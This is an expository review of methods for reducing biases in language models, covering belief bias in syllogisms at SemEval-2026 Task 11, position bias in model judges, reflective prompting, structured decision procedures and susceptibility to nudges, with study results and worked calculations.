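
*All mammals can fly. All whales are mammals. Therefore, all whales can fly.*

One of the competing teams, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, gives an example of an invalid argument with a believable conclusion:

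*All dogs have fur. Some pets have fur. Therefore, some pets are dogs.*

Some pets are dogs, but that doesn't follow from the premises, since the furry pets might all be cats. A model with belief bias (also called the content effect) tends to reject the argument about whales and accept the one about pets.

### The competition and its score

Task 11 of SemEval 2026, a workshop where research teams work on shared language-processing problems, addressed belief bias in syllogisms. The training set had 960 English syllogisms, split almost evenly among the four combinations of validity and believability. In Subtask 1, systems only had to judge whether each English syllogism was valid. Subtask 2 added irrelevant premises, Subtask 3 covered 12 languages, and Subtask 4 combined the two. Teams could use any method.

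SemEval calculated the content effect from a system's accuracy in the four groups, as the average of two gaps. The label gap is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid syllogisms that are equally believable. The belief gap is the difference between believable and unbelievable syllogisms with the same validity. (SemEval calls them the intra-plausibility and cross-plausibility content effects.)

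The label gap can be large even when a system ignores what the syllogisms are about. A system that called everything invalid would get every invalid syllogism right and every valid one wrong. Its label gap would be 100 and its belief gap 0, for a total content effect of 50. A high total therefore doesn't prove that believability influenced the answers.

The ranking used this score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

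If accuracy stayed at 100 while the content effect rose from 0 to 1, the score would fall from 100 to about 59. On the Subtask 1 test set of 191 syllogisms, one mistake is enough to cause a drop this large. It lowers accuracy by about 2 points in one group of 48, which produces a content effect of about 1 and a score of about 58. Four mistakes, one in each of four equal groups, would lower the score less, to about 98, because both gaps would be zero.

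Another team, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large a content effect chance alone would produce. For an unbiased system with accuracy *a* (as a proportion) and N syllogisms in each group, they expect about:

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

With 98% accuracy and 48 syllogisms per group, this comes to 2.3, which cuts the score to about 45. In a comparison with simulated unbiased systems, only four Subtask 1 submissions had a content effect too large to attribute to chance. Small differences in score are therefore poor evidence about belief bias.

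### Reducing a syllogism to its form

The lookup method works because the validity of a syllogism depends only on its form. Each of its three statements has one of four types, which logicians label with letters:

- A: All S are P
- E: No S are P
- I: Some S are P
- O: Some S are not P

That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, called moods. A syllogism also has three terms: the subject of the conclusion (S), the predicate of the conclusion (P), and a middle term (M), which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. The middle term can be the subject or the predicate of each premise, which gives four arrangements, called figures. Multiplying 64 moods by four figures gives 256 forms. Only 24 are valid in classical logic, which assumes that the things under discussion exist.

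In the argument about whales, S is whales, P is things that can fly, and M is mammals. Its form is "All M are P, all S are M, therefore all S are P", or AAA in the first figure, which is on the list of 24. The argument about pets has the form "All P are M, some S are M, therefore some S are P", or AII in the second figure, which is not on the list. A program that looks up these forms doesn't use the terms that S, P, and M stand for, such as whales or dogs.

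In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each syllogism in standard form, with letters in place of the terms. A fixed program then identified the mood and figure and looked them up. This method got every syllogism in Subtask 1 right and scored 100. When the same model judged the syllogisms directly, it made three errors in 191 (98.43% accuracy) and scored 45.74. Muhamad and colleagues attribute some of its errors to believable conclusions and others to phrases such as "a number of".

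Other teams had the same success with similar methods. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also looked up each syllogism's form in a table of the 24 valid forms, and they report a score of 100 on Subtask 1. R and Chopra (2026), in *AICOE-Tredence at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to find the mood and figure, and they report scores of 100 on Subtasks 1 and 3.

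These scores overstate the method's power because the strong model left so little to correct. Kartáč and colleagues used a much weaker model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It translated each statement into first-order logic, a general notation for statements about "all" and "some", and the theorem prover Prover9 checked whether the conclusion followed. This approach reached 95.29% accuracy and a score of 39.08 on the test set, ranking 19th of 35.

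More usefully, they compared versions of the system on 500 of the training syllogisms:

| What the model did | What judged validity | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the syllogism | The model | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Wrote formulas | The model | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Wrote formulas in the prover's own syntax | The prover | 86.0% | 12.2 |
| Wrote formulas in LaTeX | The prover, after automatic conversion | 95.8% | 2.3 |

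An unbiased system as accurate as the unaided model would show a content effect of about 3.7 by chance on this many syllogisms, so the model's 14.7 reflects a real bias. With the prover and LaTeX (a common way of typing mathematics), the content effect was close to the 2.0 expected by chance. This is the competition's clearest evidence that external computation can remove a model's bias.

The model did worse when it translated the text into formulas and judged them itself than when it judged the original text. The formulas still contained words such as "bird" and "flightless", so its beliefs about birds could affect its judgment. Reasoning with formulas may also have been hard for such a small model.

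The choice of notation also made a difference of about 10 points. Models have seen far more LaTeX than Prover9 syntax, and 18% of the formulas that Qwen3 wrote directly for the prover had syntax errors. Notation also mattered in a preliminary test that Muhamad and colleagues ran with Gemini. Accuracy was 98.95% with standard syllogistic form and 96.85% with first-order logic, but another notation gave 77.48%, well below the 92.10% for the original text.

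The prover made 21 apparent errors on the 500 training syllogisms, but Kartáč and colleagues attribute 10 of them to wrong labels in the data. Another nine involved ambiguities or differences between classical and modern logic. For example, "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that no flower is a plant or only that some flowers aren't. They count only two of the 21 as clear mistranslations, compared with four of the ten errors on the test set.

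### Training, prompting and steering

Shaikh and colleagues also scored 100 on Subtask 1, without using a solver or table when answering. They fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a text-classification network much smaller than the models behind chatbots. A program they wrote generated syllogisms from all 256 forms, expanding their data for this subtask to 23,524 examples. To make believable statements, the program chose nouns that form a hierarchy, such as car, vehicle and artifact. It made unbelievable statements from unrelated nouns, and filled other syllogisms with meaningless symbols so that the network could judge them only by their form.

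They also changed the training objective. One change gave more weight to whichever group the network handled worst, and another penalised the network for being more confident about some groups than others. Neither was necessary for Subtask 1, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also scored 100. In the multilingual subtask, ordinary fine-tuning left a content effect of 8.29 and an accuracy of 91.15%. The confidence penalty reduced the content effect to 1.04 and raised accuracy to 98.96%, and adding examples on which simple word-matching fails raised accuracy to 100%. But with irrelevant premises in English, the penalty on its own made the results slightly worse.

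Like the examples used to train away extrapolation, this training data came from a known rule. A table already has the answers, but it can't be applied directly to English sentences. Writing a program that turns a form into a sentence is easy, but writing one that recovers the form from any sentence a person might write is much harder. Training used sentences generated from forms to teach the network this harder task. The network has no separate encoding step, although it can still misread a sentence.

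Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used LoRA to fine-tune a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on examples in which abstract placeholders replaced real things. The model reached 96.34% accuracy and a score of 44.86. They report that this fine-tuning was more reliable than prompting, structured step-by-step reasoning and several other methods.

Li and colleagues also combined the trained model with a stronger commercial model that had made a single mistake. They used the trained model's answer on one syllogism where the two disagreed, and the score rose from 57.68 to 100. The percentages imply that the trained model made seven errors. If the same trained model was used in the combination, it disagreed with the commercial model on eight syllogisms and was right about only one. The perfect score therefore depends on how they chose that syllogism,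 and a new test would show whether their rule works.

In *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step prompting, symbolic notation, activation steering and fine-tuning. They got their best score, 31.16, by fine-tuning Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on examples of reasoning and on abstract versions of the syllogisms, then having a language model improve the prompt. Llama 3.1 scored 31.01 with the same treatment. Both scores come from held-out training data, so they don't show how the team would have placed against the others.

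Activation steering, which shifts a network's internal numbers while it runs, had looked promising for this bias. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) found an internal circuit that models use to work out syllogisms, and other parts of the network through which beliefs interfere with it. If the logic and the beliefs are partly separate, it may be possible to weaken the beliefs' influence without damaging the logic. Valentino and colleagues, who later organised the competition, tried this in 2025. According to Shaikh and colleagues, they located the layers most sensitive to content and steered the model toward formal reasoning there, in a way that depended on the input. The best result in Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison came from a fine-tuned system, but this is weak evidence against steering because that system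 also had help from its prompt.

Akinfaderin and Diallo tested four prompts with three open models on 200 syllogisms. When the models were told to start by identifying the logical structure, the average content effect was 5.2, about what an unbiased system with the same accuracy would show. With a longer prompt that included worked examples and a warning about believable but invalid arguments, it was 8.8. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised the content effect from 3.8 to 10.1 for Llama 4 Maverick but lowered it from 11.4 to 5.2 for Qwen3-32B.

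### When the solver makes things worse

Akinfaderin and Diallo's own system, FregeLogic, shows what can go wrong with a solver. Five classifiers judge whether a syllogism is valid, and the system takes the majority vote. Each classifier pairs one of three open models (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-32B) with one of the four prompts. Separately, a model extracts the three terms and the type of each statement. The Z3 solver then checks whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the syllogism is valid.

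They evaluated it by cross-validation on the 960 training syllogisms, choosing the classifiers on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, five times over. These figures can't be ranked against scores from the official test set, but they do allow a comparison between parts of the system:

| Accuracy on | Vote of five | Solver alone | Solver decides 3–2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
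| All syllogisms | 93.4% | 74.7% | 94.3% |
| Valid, believable | 95.9% | 50.5% | 95.6% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 96.0% | 53.9% | 93.8% |
| Invalid, believable | 90.2% | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 91.9% | 97.2% | 93.5% |

The solver alone recognised only 52.2% of the valid syllogisms. If the model mistakes one type of statement for another while translating a valid syllogism, or gives one term two names, the link between the premises usually breaks. The solver then correctly reports that the conclusion doesn't follow from the formulas it received. A mistranslated invalid syllogism usually stays invalid, so the error doesn't change the solver's answer.

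Muhamad and colleagues' paper contains an accidental example of this. They illustrate their method with an argument that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and any animal that does so is a feline, so all cats are animals. Their standardised version is a different argument, that all felines are animals and all cats are animals, so all cats are felines. Both arguments are invalid, so looking up the second still gives the right answer for the first.

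The solver's content effect was 26.3, far above the vote's 3.4, but this mainly reflected a bias toward rejecting arguments, whatever they were about, rather than belief bias. Based on the accuracies in the table, the solver's label gap is about 45 points and its belief gap is about 2.

Belief bias could still enter through the encoding step. In one of Akinfaderin and Diallo's examples, the premise that there are "no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass, but the model apparently encoded it as "no humans are made of glass". They blame the double negative, which is probably right, but the misreading also replaced an absurd statement with a true one. A model that favors believable readings would pass its bias to the solver in this way, though one example can't show whether that happened here.

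In another example, the model treated "birds" and "class of birds" as different terms. In a third, the error may come from the encoding rather than the model. The argument is that all roses are flowers and no flower is a tree, so some trees are not roses. This is valid only if trees exist. Akinfaderin and Diallo's encoding assumes that the subject of each "all" or "no" statement exists, which covers roses and flowers but not trees. Z3 would therefore reject the argument even if the model translated it perfectly.

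They had already tried to make the encoding more reliable by forcing the model's output into a fixed format, which cut the rate of failed extractions from about 22% to nearly zero. But a translation can have the right format and still be wrong, so a developer who monitored only failed extractions would have thought the problem was solved.

The low accuracy isn't typical of solvers. Kartáč and colleagues got 95.8% with a prover and a much smaller model on 500 syllogisms from the same training set. The difference probably comes mostly from how the two systems translate the syllogisms. Akinfaderin and Diallo told the model to copy each term exactly from the text, which could turn "rose" and "roses" into separate terms. Muhamad and colleagues saw singular and plural forms cause this kind of failure in Italian. Kartáč and colleagues instead showed the model the names it had already chosen so it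 could reuse them. Neither team tested whether this explains the gap.

### Using the solver only on close votes

Akinfaderin and Diallo got a small improvement from the same unreliable solver by consulting it only when the classifiers split 3–2, which happened on 76 of the 960 syllogisms. The solver overrode the majority 30 times and was right 19 times. The net gain of eight correct answers raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%.

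A calculator helps only if accuracy with the tool (e) exceeds unaided accuracy (b), and this condition explains both results. Across all 960 syllogisms, e was 74.7% and b, the accuracy of the vote, was 93.4%, so letting the solver decide everything lowered accuracy by almost 19 points. On the 76 close votes, the solver got eight more right than the vote did, so e was about 10.5 points higher than b. This was because the models were much less accurate where they disagreed, not because the solver had become better at recognising valid arguments. It accepted only 48.6% of the valid ones there. When Akinfaderin and Diallo let the solver decide 4–1 votes as well, accuracy fell to 91.7%, because a majority of four was usually right.

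The improvement may be luck. If every override had been a coin flip, a result at least as lopsided as 19 to 11 would occur about one time in five. Akinfaderin and Diallo also chose the 3–2 rule using the same 960 syllogisms they tested it on.

They describe the main benefit as a 16% reduction in the content effect, from 3.39 to 2.85. But an unbiased system as accurate as the vote would have an average content effect of about 4 on test sets of this size, according to Kartáč and colleagues' formula, so the vote had no clear belief bias to remove. It did tend slightly to accept too many arguments, and the solver offset this because it rejects too many.

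The solver reduced accuracy in one group, valid but unbelievable syllogisms, from 96.0% to 93.8%. All 11 of its wrong overrides rejected a valid argument, and eight of those arguments had unbelievable content. Rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable content is the kind of error the solver was meant to prevent, though 11 cases are too few to show a pattern.

Using the solver selectively is still sensible, but it requires a sign that the model is likely to be wrong, and disagreement between models is only a partial sign. If all five classifiers share a bias, they will give the same wrong answer and the system will never use the solver. Akinfaderin and Diallo found such cases among the remaining errors. Their system also needs six model calls for every syllogism, five to vote and one to translate, while the solver takes less than a hundredth of a second.

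### Comparing the two approaches

On the Subtask 1 test set, systems of both kinds got everything right:

| System | What judged validity | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Lookup table | 100% | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | Lookup table | 100% | 100 |
| Shaikh and colleagues, mDeBERTa | The trained network | 100% | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | The model, unaided | 98.43% | 45.74 |
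| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | The trained model | 96.34% | 44.86 |
| Kartáč and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Prover | 95.29% | 39.08 |

A perfect score on 191 syllogisms is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%, so the top systems may not be equally good, and this test can't show which is best. But systems using each approach got perfect scores, which shows that belief bias in syllogisms can be corrected in either the weights or the environment, at least on syllogisms like these.

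The teams used different base models, so the table can't show which approach is better either. The fairest comparison is between Li and colleagues' trained model, which made seven errors, and Kartáč and colleagues' model with a prover, which made nine. The trained model has almost twice as many parameters but belongs to an older generation. A difference of two errors means little, particularly since Kartáč and colleagues attribute most of theirs to disputed readings. Settling the question would require giving the same base model a solver in one version and fine-tuning in another, and none of these teams reports doing that.

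Muhamad and colleagues' lookup method and Shaikh and colleagues' trained network also nearly tied on the hardest subtask, which had 12 languages and irrelevant premises. The lookup method reached 90.63% accuracy and a score of 37.88, while the trained network reached 89.06% and 37.78. Kartáč and colleagues had lower accuracy than both, 84.90%, but a higher score, 45.20, because their errors were spread more evenly over the four groups.

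A bad translation usually makes the solver reject a valid argument, but irrelevant premises can have the opposite effect. If the model picks an irrelevant sentence as one of the two premises, it can turn an invalid argument into a valid syllogism, which the solver then accepts. Muhamad and colleagues observed this, so a developer can't assume that a solver's errors will always be wrong rejections.

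Syllogisms suit both approaches unusually well. All 256 forms are known, so a lookup table can cover every form and a program can generate training examples of each. Arguments in a newspaper or a meeting rarely have exactly two premises and three terms. They use words such as "most" and "probably", and they leave out premises the speaker thinks are obvious. A lookup table can't handle these arguments. A general prover can handle longer arguments, but only after the model supplies the missing premises, and a model with belief bias may be more likely to supply them when the conclusion is believable. A trained network has no such step, but Shaikh and colleagues' network can only label syllogisms, and the competition didn't test whether a chatbot trained on syllogisms would judge an editorial more fairly.

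## Checklists, fixed procedures and defaults for language models

People ask language models for many judgments that no solver or lookup table can make, such as which of two essays is better. For these, a developer who does not change the model's weights has to rely on prompts, fixed procedures and defaults.

Some of these changes are only advice. A prompt can tell a model to ignore the order of two options, but the order may affect its choice anyway. Others are procedures that the surrounding program enforces, such as asking every question twice with the options reversed. The model can't skip the second query, because the program sends it. (A surgical checklist falls somewhere in between, since a team can tick the boxes without making the checks.)

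### A judge that favours one position

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, because human judges are slow and expensive. Many of these model judges have a position bias, meaning their verdict depends on which answer comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small or inexpensive models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. A judge that picked winners at random would be inconsistent on about half the pairs, so random choice alone can't explain Llama3-8B's figure.

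The direction of position bias can change from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite for the same model on a set of summaries. Among the pairs where its verdict depended on the order, GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary 273 times and the first 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second 794 times and the first once. A developer who measured the bias on one task and gave the disadvantaged position a bonus could therefore worsen the bias on another.

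Huang and colleagues tested whether advice could reduce position bias in three models that compared pairs of answers. Without the advice, the models chose by position in 30% of cases (GPT-4o-mini), 56% (Llama-3.3-70B) and 66% (Qwen2.5-72B). The researchers then told the models to judge only the content, and that the order was random and irrelevant. The average score fell by less than one point on a scale where 100 means that both positions win equally often and 0 means that one always wins. Each model judged only 100 pairs, so the test could have missed a small benefit, but it would have detected a large one.

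The enforced alternative is to run the judge in both orders and accept a verdict only if the same answer wins twice:

| Winner when A comes first | Winner when B comes first | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A wins |
| B | B | B wins |
| A | B | Tie (the first answer won both times) |
| B | A | Tie (the second answer won both times) |

This works whichever position the judge favours, so the developer doesn't need to know which. The rule is in current use, for example in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), with GPT-5.1 as the judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it alongside the instruction to ignore order as if the two were comparable, but the instruction changed almost nothing in Huang and colleagues' test.

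Judging each pair in both orders doesn't make the judge any better at recognising quality. Suppose a judge decides a quarter of pairs purely by position and gets the rest right. If it sees each pair once, in random order, it will get about 75% of pairs right on merit and another 12.5% by luck. If it sees each pair in both orders, it will get about 75% right, record ties on the other 25% and never pick the wrong answer. If a tie earns half a point, the score is 87.5% either way. If a tie counts as an error, using both orders lowers the score by 12.5 percentage points.

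*Judging the Judges* (2026) found losses of about that size. On a set of adversarial but clear-cut pairs, the both-orders rule lowered every model's results by 3 to 13 points, because many of the ties replaced correct verdicts. Elsewhere the effect varied, and the models that benefited were those that often reversed their verdicts. Judges gave inconsistent verdicts less often, and so produced fewer ties, when the prompt included a rubric and asked for reasoning first. So better instructions can make an enforced procedure more useful, even if they wouldn't be enough alone.

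Whether the ties are worth having depends on the use. Someone comparing two chatbots over thousands of questions could randomise the order and let the position bias average out, with half as many queries. The ties are more useful when someone has to rely on a single verdict, such as which of two replies to send to a customer, because they show that the judge's verdict changes with the order.

The rule also corrects only the bias it was built for. Judges tend to favour longer answers, and changing the order of the answers does not correct that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge to penalise padding or cutting the answers to a fixed length. Cutting does not rely on the judge following an instruction, but it may remove something important.

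Testing a judge with identical answers can also miss position bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), some commercial judges declared a tie every time they compared two identical plain answers, but the order affected their verdicts when only one answer displayed something like a citation.

A developer can also change the judge's weights by training it, which *DIAL* (2026) lists as an option alongside correcting verdicts as they are made. A successfully trained judge would need only one query per pair, but the developer would still have to run it in both orders for a while to check whether the training had worked.

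### Asking the model whether it could be wrong

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, used a more general prompt than a warning about order. After GPT-4o had answered, he asked it a question that psychologists use to make people reconsider a judgment.

In one example, GPT-4o had to assign words to Sara or John. It gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "career" to John. When asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender roles and offered to revise the list. In another, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of an organ that doesn't exist, although one of the options was "I don't know or cannot answer". After the follow-up question, it pointed out that the disease appeared to be fictional. In a third, it described the "too much choice" effect without mentioning that a large review had found an average effect of virtually zero.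 It mentioned the controversy only after the follow-up question.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in three other models. This shows that the models had relevant knowledge they hadn't used. But he chose cases where the first answer had a known fault, and he didn't measure accuracy. A model that doubts its correct answers as readily as its wrong ones could end up no more accurate. If it first gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the follow-up prompt leads it to correct 10 of the 20 wrong answers but overturn 10 of the 80 right ones, its score is still 80.

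Doubt may be more useful when there is a fixed rule for using it. Hills describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people estimated a quantity, considered how they might be wrong, and estimated again. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy far more than combining the first estimate with an ordinary second guess. The participants didn't have to work out which of their estimates was better. A program could combine a model's estimates in the same way, though Hills's demonstrations stop at the model's admission that it might be wrong.

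Advice can also increase a bias. In another part of their study, Huang and colleagues gave models short business scenarios, with and without a detail designed to trigger a bias. For instance, a manager might have to estimate a product's chance of success after reading that a competitor's similar product had just done well. The model chose from eleven options between 0% and 100%. The debiasing instruction was to think carefully, rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes, and evaluate all the options fairly.

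The study calls its measure accuracy, but there is no correct answer to most of these questions. It is the share of answers that match what the same model said without the triggering detail. The table gives averages over three models for some of the biases that changed most:

| Bias | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overrating one's influence on events) | 16.5% | 24.2% |
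| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently by its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect (selling winners and keeping losers) | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% |

For hyperbolic discounting, the instruction halved the share of answers that stayed the same. Huang and colleagues suggest that such instructions may interfere with rules of thumb that work well in financial decisions. A simpler possible explanation is that an instruction to focus on expected outcomes could change a model's answer whether or not the scenario contained the trigger. If the comparison answers were produced without that instruction, the measure would count the change as bias. The results show that a sensible-sounding instruction can change answers substantially, but they do not reliably show that it makes them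 less accurate.

The study's largest gain from advice has a similar problem. On opinion questions, the debiasing condition improved the models' independence from option order by 40.5 points. In that condition, the researchers shuffled the options and the prompt said they were in random order. If a popular answer happened to come first in the original order, shuffling alone would make models pick the first option less often. So the improvement may come more from the shuffling, which a program can enforce, than from the note about it.

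### Examples, training and revision with the same content

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with training while keeping the content much the same, whereas most such comparisons change the content as well as the method. They turned each of five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people into three steps. For "stereotype replacement", the model recognises the stereotype, considers why it may be wrong, and replaces it with a neutral or evidence-based statement. Another technique is to imagine someone who contradicts the stereotype.

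They taught these steps in three ways. The first put instructions and sometimes a worked example in the prompt. The second fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of the steps, plus 100 general examples. The third let the model answer freely and then made it revise its answer by following the steps. They also combined fine-tuning with each of the other two methods.

They tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B with five bias benchmarks, and compared them with eleven earlier debiasing methods. Revision alone and training plus revision took the top two places on every model, with revision alone first on the two larger models and training plus revision first on the smallest. Training alone improved results only modestly. Scores on general reasoning questions stayed about the same or rose in most versions, whereas some of the earlier methods reduced bias but made reasoning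 much worse.

This is the closest comparison of prompting, training and procedure on the same content, but it measures stereotyping, such as whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman, and doesn't test errors of probability or logic. A model can often detect a stereotype by rereading its answer. Revision may work less well for base-rate neglect, because the model would have to detect that its reasoning left out a number.

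The test also put training at a disadvantage relative to revision, because it used only 500 debiasing examples, while Gao and colleagues used about 30,000 to correct extrapolation. The results are reported as average ranks, so they show which method did better on each benchmark but not by how much.

When Raj and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on examples about gender, it also became less biased about other groups, by up to 14.8%. They measured only the model's answers, so they don't claim that its internal processing of social information changed.

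Revision is partly enforced and partly advisory, because the program ensures a second pass but the model determines what, if anything, changes. This requires at least one more query for every answer, including those with nothing wrong.

### Estimating the parts and computing the choice

When outcomes are uncertain, a program can carry out the last step of a decision even if no formula supplies the inputs. In a simple example from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a precaution costs 50, and going without it costs 300 if a certain event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the event has a 20% chance, going without the precaution costs 0.20 × 300 = 60 on average, so the precaution is worth taking. It is no longer worth taking if the chance falls below 50/300, or about 17%.

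In that example, the prompt explains the calculation and the model carries it out. An enforced version would ask the model only how likely the event is, get the costs from the user or another source, and have a program compare the options. DeLLMa, a 2024 framework, was an early attempt to build this general kind of procedure around a language model.

*UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) is a more recent example. It requires a goal whose expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) breaks down into sums and products of separate quantities, which the model estimates independently. For a restaurant recommendation, these might be the chance of getting a table and how much the user would enjoy the meal. The model still has to find the answer with the highest expected utility, so this method is closer to structured advice than to a program that makes the choice.

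It helps to ask for probabilities and values separately because, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes, different beliefs and values can explain the same choice. A model that buys the precaution may put the chance of a loss at 20% and its size at 300, or the chance at 5% and the size at 1,200. Both give an expected loss of 60. Someone who sees only the choice can't tell whether the model overestimates the risk or cares more about the loss, and the two need different corrections.

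How much the outside calculation helps depends on where the model goes wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) studied models that could earn or lose money on contracts depending on whether they succeeded at a task. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own stated chances of success and some aversion to risk. A program with the same attitude to risk would have changed few of those decisions, and it couldn't have corrected the stated chances. If a model neglects the base rate and puts a 9% risk at 90%, the result will favor the precaution whether the model or a program does the multiplication.

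A model's stated probability may also leave out information that affects its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that this often happened in medical diagnosis. A program that receives only the probability loses that information, which helps if the missing influence was a bias, such as the order of the symptoms, but hurts if it was real evidence. The strongest models left out little, so calculating the decision outside the model is safer for them but also corrects less.

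### Checklists and rules for combining answers

A checklist splits one hard judgment into several easier ones. A program can prompt a model to check whether a report answers the question, whether every figure has a source, and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, instead of asking it whether the report is good. The program then adds up the answers. As with formulas for human experts, each rating still requires judgment.

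The evidence that such lists help model judges is thin. In *Judging the Judges*, a rubric on its own lowered GPT-4o's result by 1.0 point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that rubrics have order effects of their own across six judges and four datasets. When a judge read a single text and picked a score from a list, the position of each score in the list influenced the choice. The order of the criteria also affected the ratings.

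A program can balance out the effect of score position by repeating the evaluation so that each score appears in every position equally often. It could avoid the effect of criteria order by asking about each criterion in a separate query. However, Jhang and Filbry and colleagues both found that models gave less consistent probabilities for related events when they received the questions separately. If the criteria overlap, separate queries may therefore remove the order effect but make the scores less consistent.

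Software can also combine several attempts at the whole question. In the procedure that Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, the model writes several brief outlines of its reasoning, and a program groups similar ones. The program picks a typical outline from each group and has the model answer several times on that basis. Leaving aside a term for outside information, it then scores each answer:

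score = sum over groups of (group's share of outlines × answer's share within the group)

Suppose six of ten outlines fall in one group, where 60% of the answers are X and 40% are Y, and the other four fall in a group where every answer is Y. X scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and Y scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, so the program returns Y even though most answers in the larger group are X.

The paper reports consistent gains over other prompting methods on mathematics, common-sense questions and fact-checking. It uses "bias" to mean hidden influences from the training data that affect how the model reads and answers a question, so these gains are not evidence about anchoring or base-rate neglect in particular.

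### Defaults and nudges

A default is advisory if the model can decline it, and enforced if the program applies it without giving the model a choice. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) studied advisory defaults, along with other nudges, in a game that researchers had already run with human players.

The player sees a table of baskets and prizes. The prizes' point values always add up to 30. Each basket contains between 0 and 10 of each prize, but these numbers start out hidden, and in most versions uncovering one deducts 2 points. The player chooses a basket and earns its total value minus any deductions. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible play earns about 184.

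In half of one set of games, the player could immediately accept a default, which was the basket with the most prizes in total. This is the best basket if all the prizes are worth the same, but it may not be if one prize is worth much more than the others. Without the offer, people ended up with that basket 51% of the time, and with it, 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 33% to 99%, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it practically every time. The default raised average earnings a great deal:

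| Player | Points without default | Points with default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.0 | 178.3 |

Without the default, GPT-4o mini did worse than chance, mostly because it spent too much uncovering numbers. With the default, it earned nearly as much as perfect play would have. The default improved its results without changing its weights or making it more skilled at the game.

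Cherep and colleagues describe the models as hypersensitive, and they found that most models accepted the default just as readily when another basket was better. But the players couldn't see the numbers before deciding, and accepting every time earned more than any of them earned without the offer, so high acceptance was a good strategy in this game. With a worse default, it could have lowered their earnings. If the default basket had been worth 120 points and GPT-4o had still accepted it every time, it would have earned 120 instead of the 163 it earned without the offer.

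The games with suggestions come closer to showing such harm. At the start of some games, a message recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its most plentiful prize. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, compared with 62% to 99% for the models. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned about 171 points, matching people. With them, it earned less than 159, while people's earnings hardly changed. Other suggestions came after the player had chosen, and most models also accepted these more often than people did, sometimes giving up a better basket for a worse one.

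Some models were no easier to nudge than people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the default basket about as often as people did, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini were less likely than people to accept a late suggestion. In games where the numbers for one randomly chosen prize were cheaper to uncover, most models were less likely than people to start with that prize. But people used the cheap information less often when it concerned an unimportant prize, and the models made less of this adjustment. Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them examples of human play didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges.

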